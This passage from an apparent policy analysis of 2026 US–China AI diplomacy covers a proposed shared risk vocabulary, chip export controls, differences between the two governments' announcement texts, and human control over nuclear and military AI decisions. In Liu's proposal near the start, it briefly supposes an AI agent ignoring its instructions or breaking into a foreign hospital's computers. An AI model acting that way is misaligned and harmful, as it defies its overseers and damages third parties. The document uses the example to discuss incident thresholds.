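The most detailed Chinese suggestion came from Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). This Beijing think tank is linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal on 30 September, days after the Washington summit, and the South Korean news agency Newspim summarised that report in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어' 만들자 美에 제안*.

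Liu does not speak for the Chinese government, which has not publicly adopted his plan. Officials have probably at least seen it, given his institute's connections. It would be safer to base any reply on his original Chinese text, because terms such as "response level" have since been translated into English and Korean.

Liu thinks the two governments should begin with a common understanding of new AI risks and build trust from there. They would not need the same industrial policy, and neither would have to share core technology or model parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They would need terms that officials, companies and researchers in both countries understand in the same way. Newspim listed three questions that he wants these terms to answer:

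- How much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident?
- At what point should developers slow or stop training because the risk has grown?

He doubts that governments can draw a clear line between safe and dangerous while the technology is changing so fast, so he prefers a response that scales with the risk. For example, an agent that ignored its instructions inside a laboratory might warrant an exchange of technical notes, and one that got into a foreign hospital's computers an immediate conversation between senior officials.

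Governments can adjust a scale of responses without reopening the whole agreement each time a new model appears. But a scale also lets a government place its own incident on a lower level at the worst moment. Outsiders can apply a fixed line more easily. Yet even the line on self-improvement that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024 depends on agreeing what counts as improvement, so the two governments would need much of Liu's vocabulary with either approach.

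American officials would probably object to other parts of the plan. Liu wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, arguing that many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. His third question would bring limits on training into the talks, which Trump has ruled out. A first session could set that question aside and work on defining an incident, which both governments need to do anyway for the channel they have announced.

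### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some systematic evidence about where such a vocabulary already exists. It compares 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. It excludes international declarations to focus on how each country describes AI at home.

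The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and picked out 430 passages, which they sorted by type of risk and by method of governing AI. Two researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and discussed the cases where their own judgments differed. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the passages agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

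| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluating models; attacking them on purpose to find faults; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
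| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The moderate category contains the subjects that matter most for the AI dialogue, and the details show why they aren't rated higher. Both countries' documents mention chemical dangers, for instance. Biden's executive order on AI treated these as a question of how much more an AI model could help someone build a weapon than the internet already does. A think tank tied to China's industry ministry also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but as a type of illegal content, grouped with gambling and pornography. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run quite different tests. This is good evidence for Liu's view that the two sides should settle their terms first.

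Siddiqui and colleagues also recommended where to discuss each subject. The governments would discuss testing for capabilities that threaten national security and keeping advanced AI away from non-state groups. Although reliability had the strongest overlap, commercial questions about it would go to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. An industry coalition would handle the labelling of AI-generated content, and unofficial talks would take up newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power.

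The study is partly out of date because its American evidence relied heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. The researchers acknowledged this and argued that American policy had been fairly continuous from one administration to the next. The two countries' passages also came from different kinds of sources. Executive agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones. Agreement between a White House order and a white paper by the Chinese company Alibaba doesn't show that the two governments agree. The ratings also rest on the judgement of the researchers, who did not formally measure how consistently different readers would sort the passages.

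Some of the results may now be too pessimistic. In 2024 the researchers found only limited Chinese concern about AI systems that act on their own or evade human control, but by September 2026 Liu was putting dangerous autonomy at the top of his list. The weak rating for information disclosure is more worrying, because an incident channel depends on companies telling their governments what went wrong. The table can help officials plan a first session, but the researchers warned that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where there is common ground, so a subject with weak overlap may need the most time.

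### Whether to keep chip restrictions separate

Linkage means making progress on one subject depend on another. Greer said the New York talks did not cover export controls on AI chips or the equipment for making them. According to Stanciuc, however, these controls are what the Chinese government has most consistently wanted to reopen. Eight weeks after the talks, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, and the new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

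Washington already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same computing power from data centres in other countries. The rule is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies computing power above a set limit. That limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Chips already in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the owner starts renting them out in this way. Exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need licences, with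 an exception for certain American-linked companies.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the rule's stated purpose as stopping foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The timing may have had more to do with politics in Washington. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia. The Commerce Department announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interpreted that phrase as a sign of the split inside the administration. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue for the United States, also directed the new chip restrictions.

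The argument for keeping the subjects apart is that neither side is likely to give way on chips, while an AI accident could hurt both at any time. An incident channel that had to wait for a settlement on chips might never open. Including chips would also make the dialogue harder to defend in Washington, where John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised the new rule. Lawder reported that Bessent has argued Beijing wants to discuss guardrails only because the United States leads in AI. If Bessent is right, selling China more chips would weaken its interest in the talks. His claim is hard to test, because a government that felt it was falling behind could equally decide that safety talks were a way to keep it behind.

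Liu also supports separation. He wants a minimum system for managing risk that would survive even if technological competition got worse. But he wrote this before the November rule, and Chinese officials responded to the rule in quite different terms.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the US restrictions departed from the consensus between the two presidents (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). Both ministries object that Washington cannot promise a stable relationship at summits and restrict Chinese companies between summits.

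A Chinese negotiator could argue that keeping chip restrictions separate from the AI talks favours the government that already has the advantage, because the United States keeps its restrictions while asking China for information about its AI systems. American officials may not always keep the two issues separate. CNA noted American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. When reporters asked him on 16 November about divisions in his administration over how hard to press China, he replied that you wouldn't want to insult China "just before you get there". The date of the summit may therefore have affected chip policy, even though chips were not on the AI agenda.

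There is also a technical reason the separation may not last. Biden's order required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and Chinese scholars have proposed similar thresholds. If the AI dialogue turns to which models need testing, officials may have to discuss how much computing power each country's companies have and how they obtained it, which would make chips difficult to avoid.

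The November evidence is mixed so far. The rule did not keep AI out of the Shenzhen meeting, but no AI session is on record since then. Guo thought the chances of safety talks had probably fallen, though she blamed both the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China and the infighting in Washington. The rule may have contributed, but neither government has said so.

The Chinese objection justifies planning for the next dispute, but not adding chips to the AI agenda now. The two governments could agree in advance that new trade restrictions will not close the incident channel or cancel meetings of the technical group. Neither would have to give up any restriction or drop any complaint. The agreement would matter most to the duty officers, who would know they could still answer calls while their ministers were threatening each other.

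## What the 2026 texts commit each side to

In September 2026 each government announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel in three sentences. Those sentences commit the two countries to hold one meeting and set up a line of communication, leaving the details to later talks. On 20 November Trump went further, saying that he and Xi would make "joint guardrails" for AI, but neither government has published a text that contains any.

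### How to judge an announcement

The following procedure works for any agreement that two governments announce separately.

1. **Get each government's own text, in every language it published.** Reposts help with finding the originals but can't replace them. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the White House fact sheet with a reworded opening and an added complaint about "malicious national media". Translations can also differ on points that matter. In the 1979 communiqué on diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" China's position on Taiwan in English, while the Chinese text has a verb closer to "recognises".
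2. **Compare the texts clause by clause, and with earlier announcements.** Look for different verbs and dates, and for items that only one side lists. If a promise has appeared before, find out what happened to it the first time.
3. **Mark who must do what, by when, and how anyone would know.** Leave a blank where there is no answer. It is tempting to fill the blanks from press interviews, but an official can drop a remark to a reporter far more easily than a published sentence.
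4. **Give each clause its own stage on the six-stage scale.** One summit can produce a detailed tariff arrangement and a vague sentence on AI, so a single mark for the whole summit would mean little.

Coal shows why the second and third steps are both necessary. The White House wrote that China will import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028. That clause has a buyer, a quantity and two deadlines, so anyone can check it against customs figures. But the Chinese list of eight outcomes does not mention coal, although it endorses the trade teams' results in general. Both governments published the AI sentences, but these contain very little that anyone could check.

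### The September texts, clause by clause

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, Washington time. Xinhua published China's list in Chinese a little over four hours later, and the English version appeared on the Chinese foreign ministry's website after that. Some sentences are almost identical in the two English texts, including one about the countries' alliance in the Second World War and one about two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The governments had probably agreed on much of the wording beforehand, though Chinese translators could also have borrowed from the American text. Either way, the Chinese side probably knew the American wording and deliberately departed from it where the texts differ.

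In both English texts, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The texts otherwise differ only in small ways, but some of these differences affect what each government has promised.

The American and Chinese texts differ on whether the dialogue already exists. According to the American text, the two countries "established" it. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's English list, they "agree on the establishment" of it, and the Chinese wording also means that they agree to set it up. If no session followed, an American official could still say that the dialogue existed, while a Chinese official could say that the two sides were still creating it.

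After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina. When the governments announced the dialogue again in September, they set a month for the next session and added the incident channel.

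The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while both Chinese versions say it would take place in November. A session in late October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. Most readers would probably take "by November" to mean by the end of the month, but read strictly, it could mean before the month began, which would have made a session on 27 November late. A session in December would miss both dates.

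The 2026 texts fit the Chinese count of sessions, which starts with the New York talks, better than the American count. Both English texts refer to the "next exchange", and the Chinese text to the "next dialogue", which implies that one had already taken place.

The two English texts on the incident channel differ only in the name of the technology. In both, the governments have only agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel". The Chinese text omits "bilateral", but in it "the two sides" agree to the channel, so the omission probably has no practical effect. None of the versions gives a date for opening the channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' AI sentences accurately, but its headline likens the channel to a nuclear hotline, a comparison neither government made in those sentences.

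| Question | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| What will the dialogue do? | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| When is the next session? | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Which agency leads? | Missing | Missing |
| When will the channel open? | Missing | Missing |
| What counts as an incident? | Missing | Missing |
| What information must each side share? | Missing | Missing |
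| What happens if one side stays silent? | Missing | Missing |

The gap on leadership is the easiest to fill from other sources. According to China National Radio, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that He Lifeng and Bessent, as the "leads" for their sides, had held the first talks on AI. The spokesman may have meant that they lead the trade consultations, where those AI talks took place. Neither government named either man in its sentences on AI, so each could still appoint someone else without departing from the text.

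Without a definition of "incident", a government that says nothing about a breach by one of its companies' AI agents can argue that the breach was not an incident. Even if both sides agreed that it was, they have promised only that a channel will exist, not that they will report anything. The other government could complain about the silence, but could not point to a commitment that it violated.

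The AI item in the Chinese list could have been firmer. In the trade item, the two presidents endorse the results of the trade talks and "give instructions that they be implemented", but the AI item contains no such instruction. A Chinese official who wants time and staff for AI work can therefore cite only an agreement to establish something, not a presidential order like the one that supports work on tariff cuts.

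On the six-stage scale, the incident channel belongs at stage 2, because both governments recorded it but neither has a working procedure. The AI dialogue came close to stage 3 in September, when it had a date but no named leads. November has passed with no session on public record and no new date, so stage 2 is the safer rating for the dialogue as well.

### Whether Xi agreed to say "super intelligence"

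The texts differ most clearly on what to call the technology. The White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies". The Chinese list has no such item and uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI throughout.

Trump made a weaker claim than the White House. He wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. When asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". It added that all parties could discuss the matter in depth and "seek consensus" as the technology develops. A government that had already agreed would have little reason to suggest seeking consensus. The reply politely avoids both contradicting Trump and adopting his term.

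Xinhua's Chinese readout of the November meeting in Shenzhen supports this reading. In it, Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence", while the summary of Trump's remarks uses the Chinese for "super intelligence". The Chinese government is therefore willing to print the term when reporting Trump's remarks, but not when reporting its own position. The agreement on the name belongs at stage 1, since only the American side has recorded it.

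The name could cause practical trouble later. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. If an official read "SI incidents" that way, the channel would cover only systems more powerful than today's, and an attack by a present-day agent might fall outside it. Trump evidently means AI in general, but the phrase "applicable emerging technologies" leaves unclear which AI systems he has in mind. The two governments can fix this without agreeing on a name by adding a sentence that says "SI" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese text refer to the same systems, preferably with a few examples.

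### "Joint guardrails" and the Shenzhen readout

The same procedure yields few specific commitments from Trump's announcement of 20 November. He told reporters at the White House that super intelligence "may be too super", and that he and Xi had agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country.

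The announcement names the two presidents and states an intention, but gives no other details. The day before, Trump had told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to set at least some minimal limits, and when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, a report for the Hong Kong site HK01.

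The choice of attendees may help explain the lack of detail. United Daily News named finance, trade and foreign policy officials on both sides, but nobody from a defence ministry or a technical agency. The list may be incomplete, and leaders rarely settle technical questions at a summit. Still, if a draft on guardrails had existed, someone who had worked on it would probably have attended.

The Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention guardrails. It is useful to sort its sentences by who is speaking:

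- **Xi.** The two countries need to talk and coordinate more, guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the official English version, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).
- **Trump.** The two sides should cooperate more on farm products, energy and super intelligence, among other fields.
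- **Both sides.** They agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

Only the last of these sentences is an agreement, and it does not mention AI. Press reports can make separate statements look like a joint commitment. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported, citing the readout, that both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI. In the readout itself, each president separately calls for something of the kind, in different terms. The overlap is encouraging, but neither president has promised the other anything specific.

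The action plan is the next document to look for. The readout gives no deadline for it and names no author. If the published plan has an AI section with a named lead and a date, the dialogue will have reached stage 3. If it leaves AI out, the November remarks will look more like conversation than policy.

An American text could have settled some of this, but the White House had not released a readout when CNA reported on the summit's outcome, and none has come to light since. The American record therefore consists of remarks by Trump and Bessent, including Bessent's claim about human involvement in military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by 28 November how to put that involvement into practice. Joint guardrails belong at stage 1 because one leader has announced them but the other government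 has not recorded them.

Trump also had a political reason to present the trip as a success. His party had just lost both chambers of Congress, and James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win". This is a reason to wait for a text, though it doesn't show that he invented the guardrails. The election also makes it harder for him to keep promises he makes abroad, as Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA. If the guardrails required a new American law, Trump would need votes from a Congress that the other party will control from January.

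A published commitment can be one sentence, such as this invented example: "By 1 July 2027 each government will require companies to test frontier models for their ability to attack computer networks before release, and will tell the other which tests the companies ran." It specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, and would belong at stage 5. It would not reach stage 6, because neither government could check the other's report.

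### Guardrails without brakes

Trump's remarks on AI limits during the autumn were mixed. The Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed. On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the dialogue and the channel, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. After the summit he told reporters that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. In the same remarks, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he called his talks with Xi on the subject lengthy but also said they had not spent much time on it.

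Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on 19 November that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI. On 20 November he announced joint guardrails with China. At the same press conference, according to Global Times, he said "Whoever wins SI wins".

These statements could be compatible. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Trump's objection to global rules also leaves room for a deal between two countries. On this view, "guardrails" would cover dangers neither government wants, such as criminals getting hold of powerful models, and "no brakes" would rule out limits on how fast companies can develop AI.

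Many safeguards are partly guardrails and partly brakes. A rule that companies must test a model before release sounds like a guardrail, but it is a brake to a company that has to delay a model because it failed. Accident notifications slow nobody down, while a joint limit on training clearly would. An American negotiator could probably propose notifications, exchanges of testing methods and measures against criminal groups without contradicting anything Trump has said, but would need to ask the White House before proposing mandatory testing.

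The September texts are consistent with Trump's remark about brakes, since exchanging views and opening a channel don't require any company to slow down. The remark matters more for the guardrails. It came first and Trump has not withdrawn it, so an official who opposes a proposed safeguard can cite it.

### Whether this is near the most the two countries can do

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has suggested that the US–China relationship may not allow much more than results like these. There are good reasons to agree with him. Each government sees the other as its main rival in AI, the United States is still tightening chip restrictions, and both presidents would have to defend any limits on their countries' companies to a domestic audience. If he is right, critics who fault the September lists for containing no safeguards are asking for more than any US–China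 text on AI could currently deliver.

Others see the contacts between officials as an achievement in themselves. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called for "much more modest expectations" than agreed red lines. It recommended regular meetings between technical experts in the main government agencies, and argued that these should not involve trading concessions. The aisafetychina newsletter welcomed the May announcement because it promised to end a two-year freeze and could lead to more substantial results. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wanted more after Shenzhen. He told Global Times that the leaders had already reached consensus on a range of issues, and that working teams should now communicate more to put it into practice.

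None of these views predicts that the two governments will soon agree on limits to AI development, but they differ on how much regular meetings are worth without such limits. The argument for working groups is reasonable, but so far it applies better to agriculture than to AI. The September fact sheet announced a working group on farm trade, which met in November. The AI sentences created no working group, and there are no reports that the experts Brookings wants to bring together have met under the dialogue.

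McGuire's view is also more convincing about safeguards than about the details missing from the September texts. The two governments could name a lead agency, set a date for opening the channel and agree on three or four examples of an incident without giving up any technology or slowing any company. The state of the relationship may explain why there is no limit on training frontier models, but it doesn't explain why nobody has published the name of the official who would answer calls on the channel.

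## Human control of nuclear weapons and military decisions

The United States and China have come closer to shared wording on human control of weapons than on any other AI safeguard. In November 2024, both governments published the same commitment about nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Bessent announced a broader rule for military operations, but neither government has put it in writing.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

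Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to both the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry's English account, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both accounts add that the two countries should develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague to guide an officer or an engineer.

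The presidents signed no joint statement, but their governments published matching sentences on the nuclear commitment, which is unlikely to be an accident. The matching wording puts the commitment at stage 5 of the six-stage scale.

In Lima, Biden and Xi promised only that a human would make the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is one step in a long chain. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, officers judge whether a warning is real, staff prepare options, a leader chooses one, and crews carry out the order. Biden and Xi did not mention software that detects an attack or recommends targets.

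The gap on early warning is the most serious. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards a posture in which it could launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warhead lands. A leader in that position would have minutes to decide and little to go on except the warning. If an AI system produced a false warning, a human would still decide whether to launch, as the Lima sentence requires, but that decision could be catastrophic.

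Conventional weapons are also missing. Some radars and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If autonomous drones destroyed one, the country that lost it might think a nuclear attack was coming, even though people had kept control of every nuclear weapon.

The American government had already accepted wider wording. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover early warning and targeting advice, and "executing" the launch crews. In September 2024 about 60 governments endorsed the same wording at a summit in Seoul, but China did not. Two months later Xi accepted the shorter version. He may have been willing to state a principle but not to say anything about how Chinese warning systems work. China may also have had unrelated reasons for not endorsing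 a document drafted by an American ally.

Neither country was known to be planning to let a computer order a launch, so they gave up very little by agreeing to the Lima statement. This probably made agreement easier, and it is also a reason not to expect much change afterwards.

### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC in three different ways, which The Straits Times quoted:

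- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

These are different rules. If a general approved a week of air strikes and an AI system then picked each target by itself, that would comply with the third version, because a human launched the operation, but it would break the first. The Czech site Centrum.cz also raised the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack. If approving the operation is enough, the rule would change very little, since armies normally start major operations only when someone orders them.

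Frudd (2026) noted in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that The Epoch Times had asked the White House for more detail and had received no answer by publication. No later text from either government was known by early December.

Chinese confirmation is also missing. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi wants AI to remain under human control but does not mention armed forces. The position was not new. The Next Web's report on Xi's September talks with Trump in Washington had the headline *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). Xi's words in Shenzhen are therefore weak evidence that the two men agreed on anything new about weapons there.

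The closest Chinese statement came on 24 September, when the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that humans should lead in military uses of AI and that weapon systems should always stay under human control, according to Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026). This makes Bessent's account more plausible, because Xi could have agreed to such a rule without changing his government's stated policy. But Jiang spoke eight weeks before the meeting, in answer to a reporter's question about American media reports that US forces were using AI widely in operations.

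There is also little sign that anyone prepared a military agreement for Shenzhen. Bessent had spoken in New York the week before of keeping human judgement in command of the technology, but the Shenzhen plans reported in Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) did not include military decisions. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, was in Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November, not in Shenzhen, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026).

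The most likely explanation is that the two presidents agreed on a general principle in conversation and Bessent turned it into a rule when he described it on television. His claim belongs at stage 1 for now because only the American side has recorded it. A journalist in Beijing could easily test it by asking the foreign ministry whether "human control" applies to military operations and whether the presidents agreed on that.

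### What human control could require in practice

In a hypothetical case, an AI system watching a coastline reports with 94% confidence that a convoy of trucks is moving anti-ship missiles into firing position, and it recommends a strike. The duty officer has 45 seconds to decide. Her screen shows one map, which the system has drawn from the same sensor data it used to identify the trucks. She can approve with one button, but if she refuses she has to write a justification for her superior. She has approved the last 60 recommendations without being told that any of them was wrong, and she approves this one too.

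The log will record that a human approved the strike. But the system's identification of the convoy in effect determined the outcome, because nothing on the officer's screen could have shown her that the trucks were carrying grain. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation automation bias. Training can reduce it but would not have given this officer any more information.

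To have real control, a person needs at least the authority to approve or withhold approval, the freedom to refuse, enough time to decide, and information that does not come from the system making the recommendation.

| What the person needs | Sign that it is missing | What governments could agree |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to approve | One approval covers a whole campaign | A list of actions that need separate approval |
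| Freedom to refuse | The system goes ahead unless someone stops it | No answer counts as a refusal |
| Time | Officers spend seconds on each target | A minimum review time, except when defending against incoming fire |
| Independent information | Every screen relies on the same model | A second source that the system has not processed |

The best-known argument for independent information comes from the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radars did not confirm it. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as launches. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment might be more accurate on most days, but it would keep an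 officer from checking one source against the other, as Petrov did.

When human control over military decisions weakens, the time spent on review is often the first thing lost. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target recommended by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military disputed his account and said Lavender was only a database that analysts used to cross-check intelligence. If Abraham was right, a human approved each of those strikes after only a cursory check.

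American and Chinese forces are both tempted to use AI in military decisions. In May the Nigerian site News Times (2026) wrote that US officials had boasted that AI helped them choose targets in the war with Iran. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He said that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations.

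Liao also thinks governments lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Writing some would be a sensible first task for officials, because it is easier to agree on what the officer in the coastline case should have had on her screen than on a definition of human control, and neither side would have to describe its real systems.

Freedom to refuse is limited when the order is to use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone can give that order, and no other official has to agree. An officer may refuse an unlawful order, but the system is designed to carry out a valid one quickly. "Human control" of the American nuclear decision therefore means control by one person, who might have less than ten minutes to decide if missiles were already on the way, and rules about AI would not change that.

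### What each country's own rules allow

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive does not ban such weapons, but designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some are exempt from these reviews, such as operator-supervised systems that defend ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

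A weapon could therefore pass every American review and still select its own targets. Such a weapon would be hard to reconcile with the first version of Bessent's rule, but not with the third.

Congress has gone further than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, which Biden signed five weeks after the Lima meeting, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, or weaken the checks that confirm an order is genuine. This is a statement of policy with no penalty for breaking it, and it does not clearly cover early warning.

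American rules on human control could become stricter or looser. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. The plans do not show that the United States is giving up human control, because the command could also write stricter instructions for its operators.

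China has published position papers but no counterpart to the American directive. In a 2021 paper on military AI, it told other governments that weapon systems should remain under human control. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that are lethal, act without any human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that go beyond what people expect.

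A weapon would need all five features to fall under the Chinese ban. A drone that chose and killed its own targets would be outside it if an operator could call it back. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so the proposal would prohibit very little that anyone is likely to build. At its 2025 military parade, China showed drones designed to fly autonomously alongside fighter jets, as News Times noted. Without a published directive, outsiders cannot tell who in the Chinese army has to approve the use of such drones, or when.

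### How the two governments have acted in wider forums

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The text at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, was more specific, including on nuclear weapons, and the United States endorsed it but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.

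The American position has shifted in the same way at the United Nations. In December 2023 the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly expressed concern and asked the Secretary-General for a report. China abstained. In December 2025 the United States, unlike China, voted against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. The Trump administration also opposed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, although Congress had made human action part of American policy a year earlier.

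That last vote suggests that UN votes are not a simple measure of a government's views on human control. A government can agree with a safeguard and still vote against it because it dislikes the forum, the sponsors or the prospect of a treaty. Trump's dislike of global regulation could by itself explain much of the American change. Chinese diplomats, by contrast, want the UN to lead on governing AI, but they have been slow to accept detailed wording on weapons at the UN.

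UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In November 2026 he said that such weapons were politically unacceptable and that states must ban them, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). Bessent's rule would fall well short of a ban, because a state could keep a human involved in its major operations and still own autonomous weapons.

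Both governments have been more willing to accept general principles than definitions. A bilateral text might achieve more, as it did in Lima, because neither government would have to accept a treaty or satisfy dozens of other delegations. The Assembly usually takes its final votes on these resolutions in December, and this year's will be the first since Bessent's announcement. If the United States returned to voting in favour, that would be modest evidence that the Shenzhen conversation had reached the people who write its voting instructions.

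### Why verification is hard, and what a pledge is worth without it

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot as easily verify that a weapon requires human approval, because that depends on software an operator may be able to change in minutes after they leave. A demonstration would show only how one system behaved that day. After an attack, investigators could not tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program had chosen the target. The attacker's records might show this, but the attacker would hold them and could alter them.

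More thorough inspection would create a security risk. To confirm that people control a nuclear command system, foreign experts would need to know how orders travel through it and how officers check them, and that knowledge would also help an enemy block or forge orders. Neither government is likely to allow such inspection, and both would have good reasons to refuse even if they were honest.

The value of an unverified pledge depends on whether each side would want to keep it anyway. Both sides probably would want to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, because no leader gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war and few would want to hand over their most important power. The Lima pledge can therefore hold without inspectors, but for the same reason it is hard to credit it for either side's restraint.

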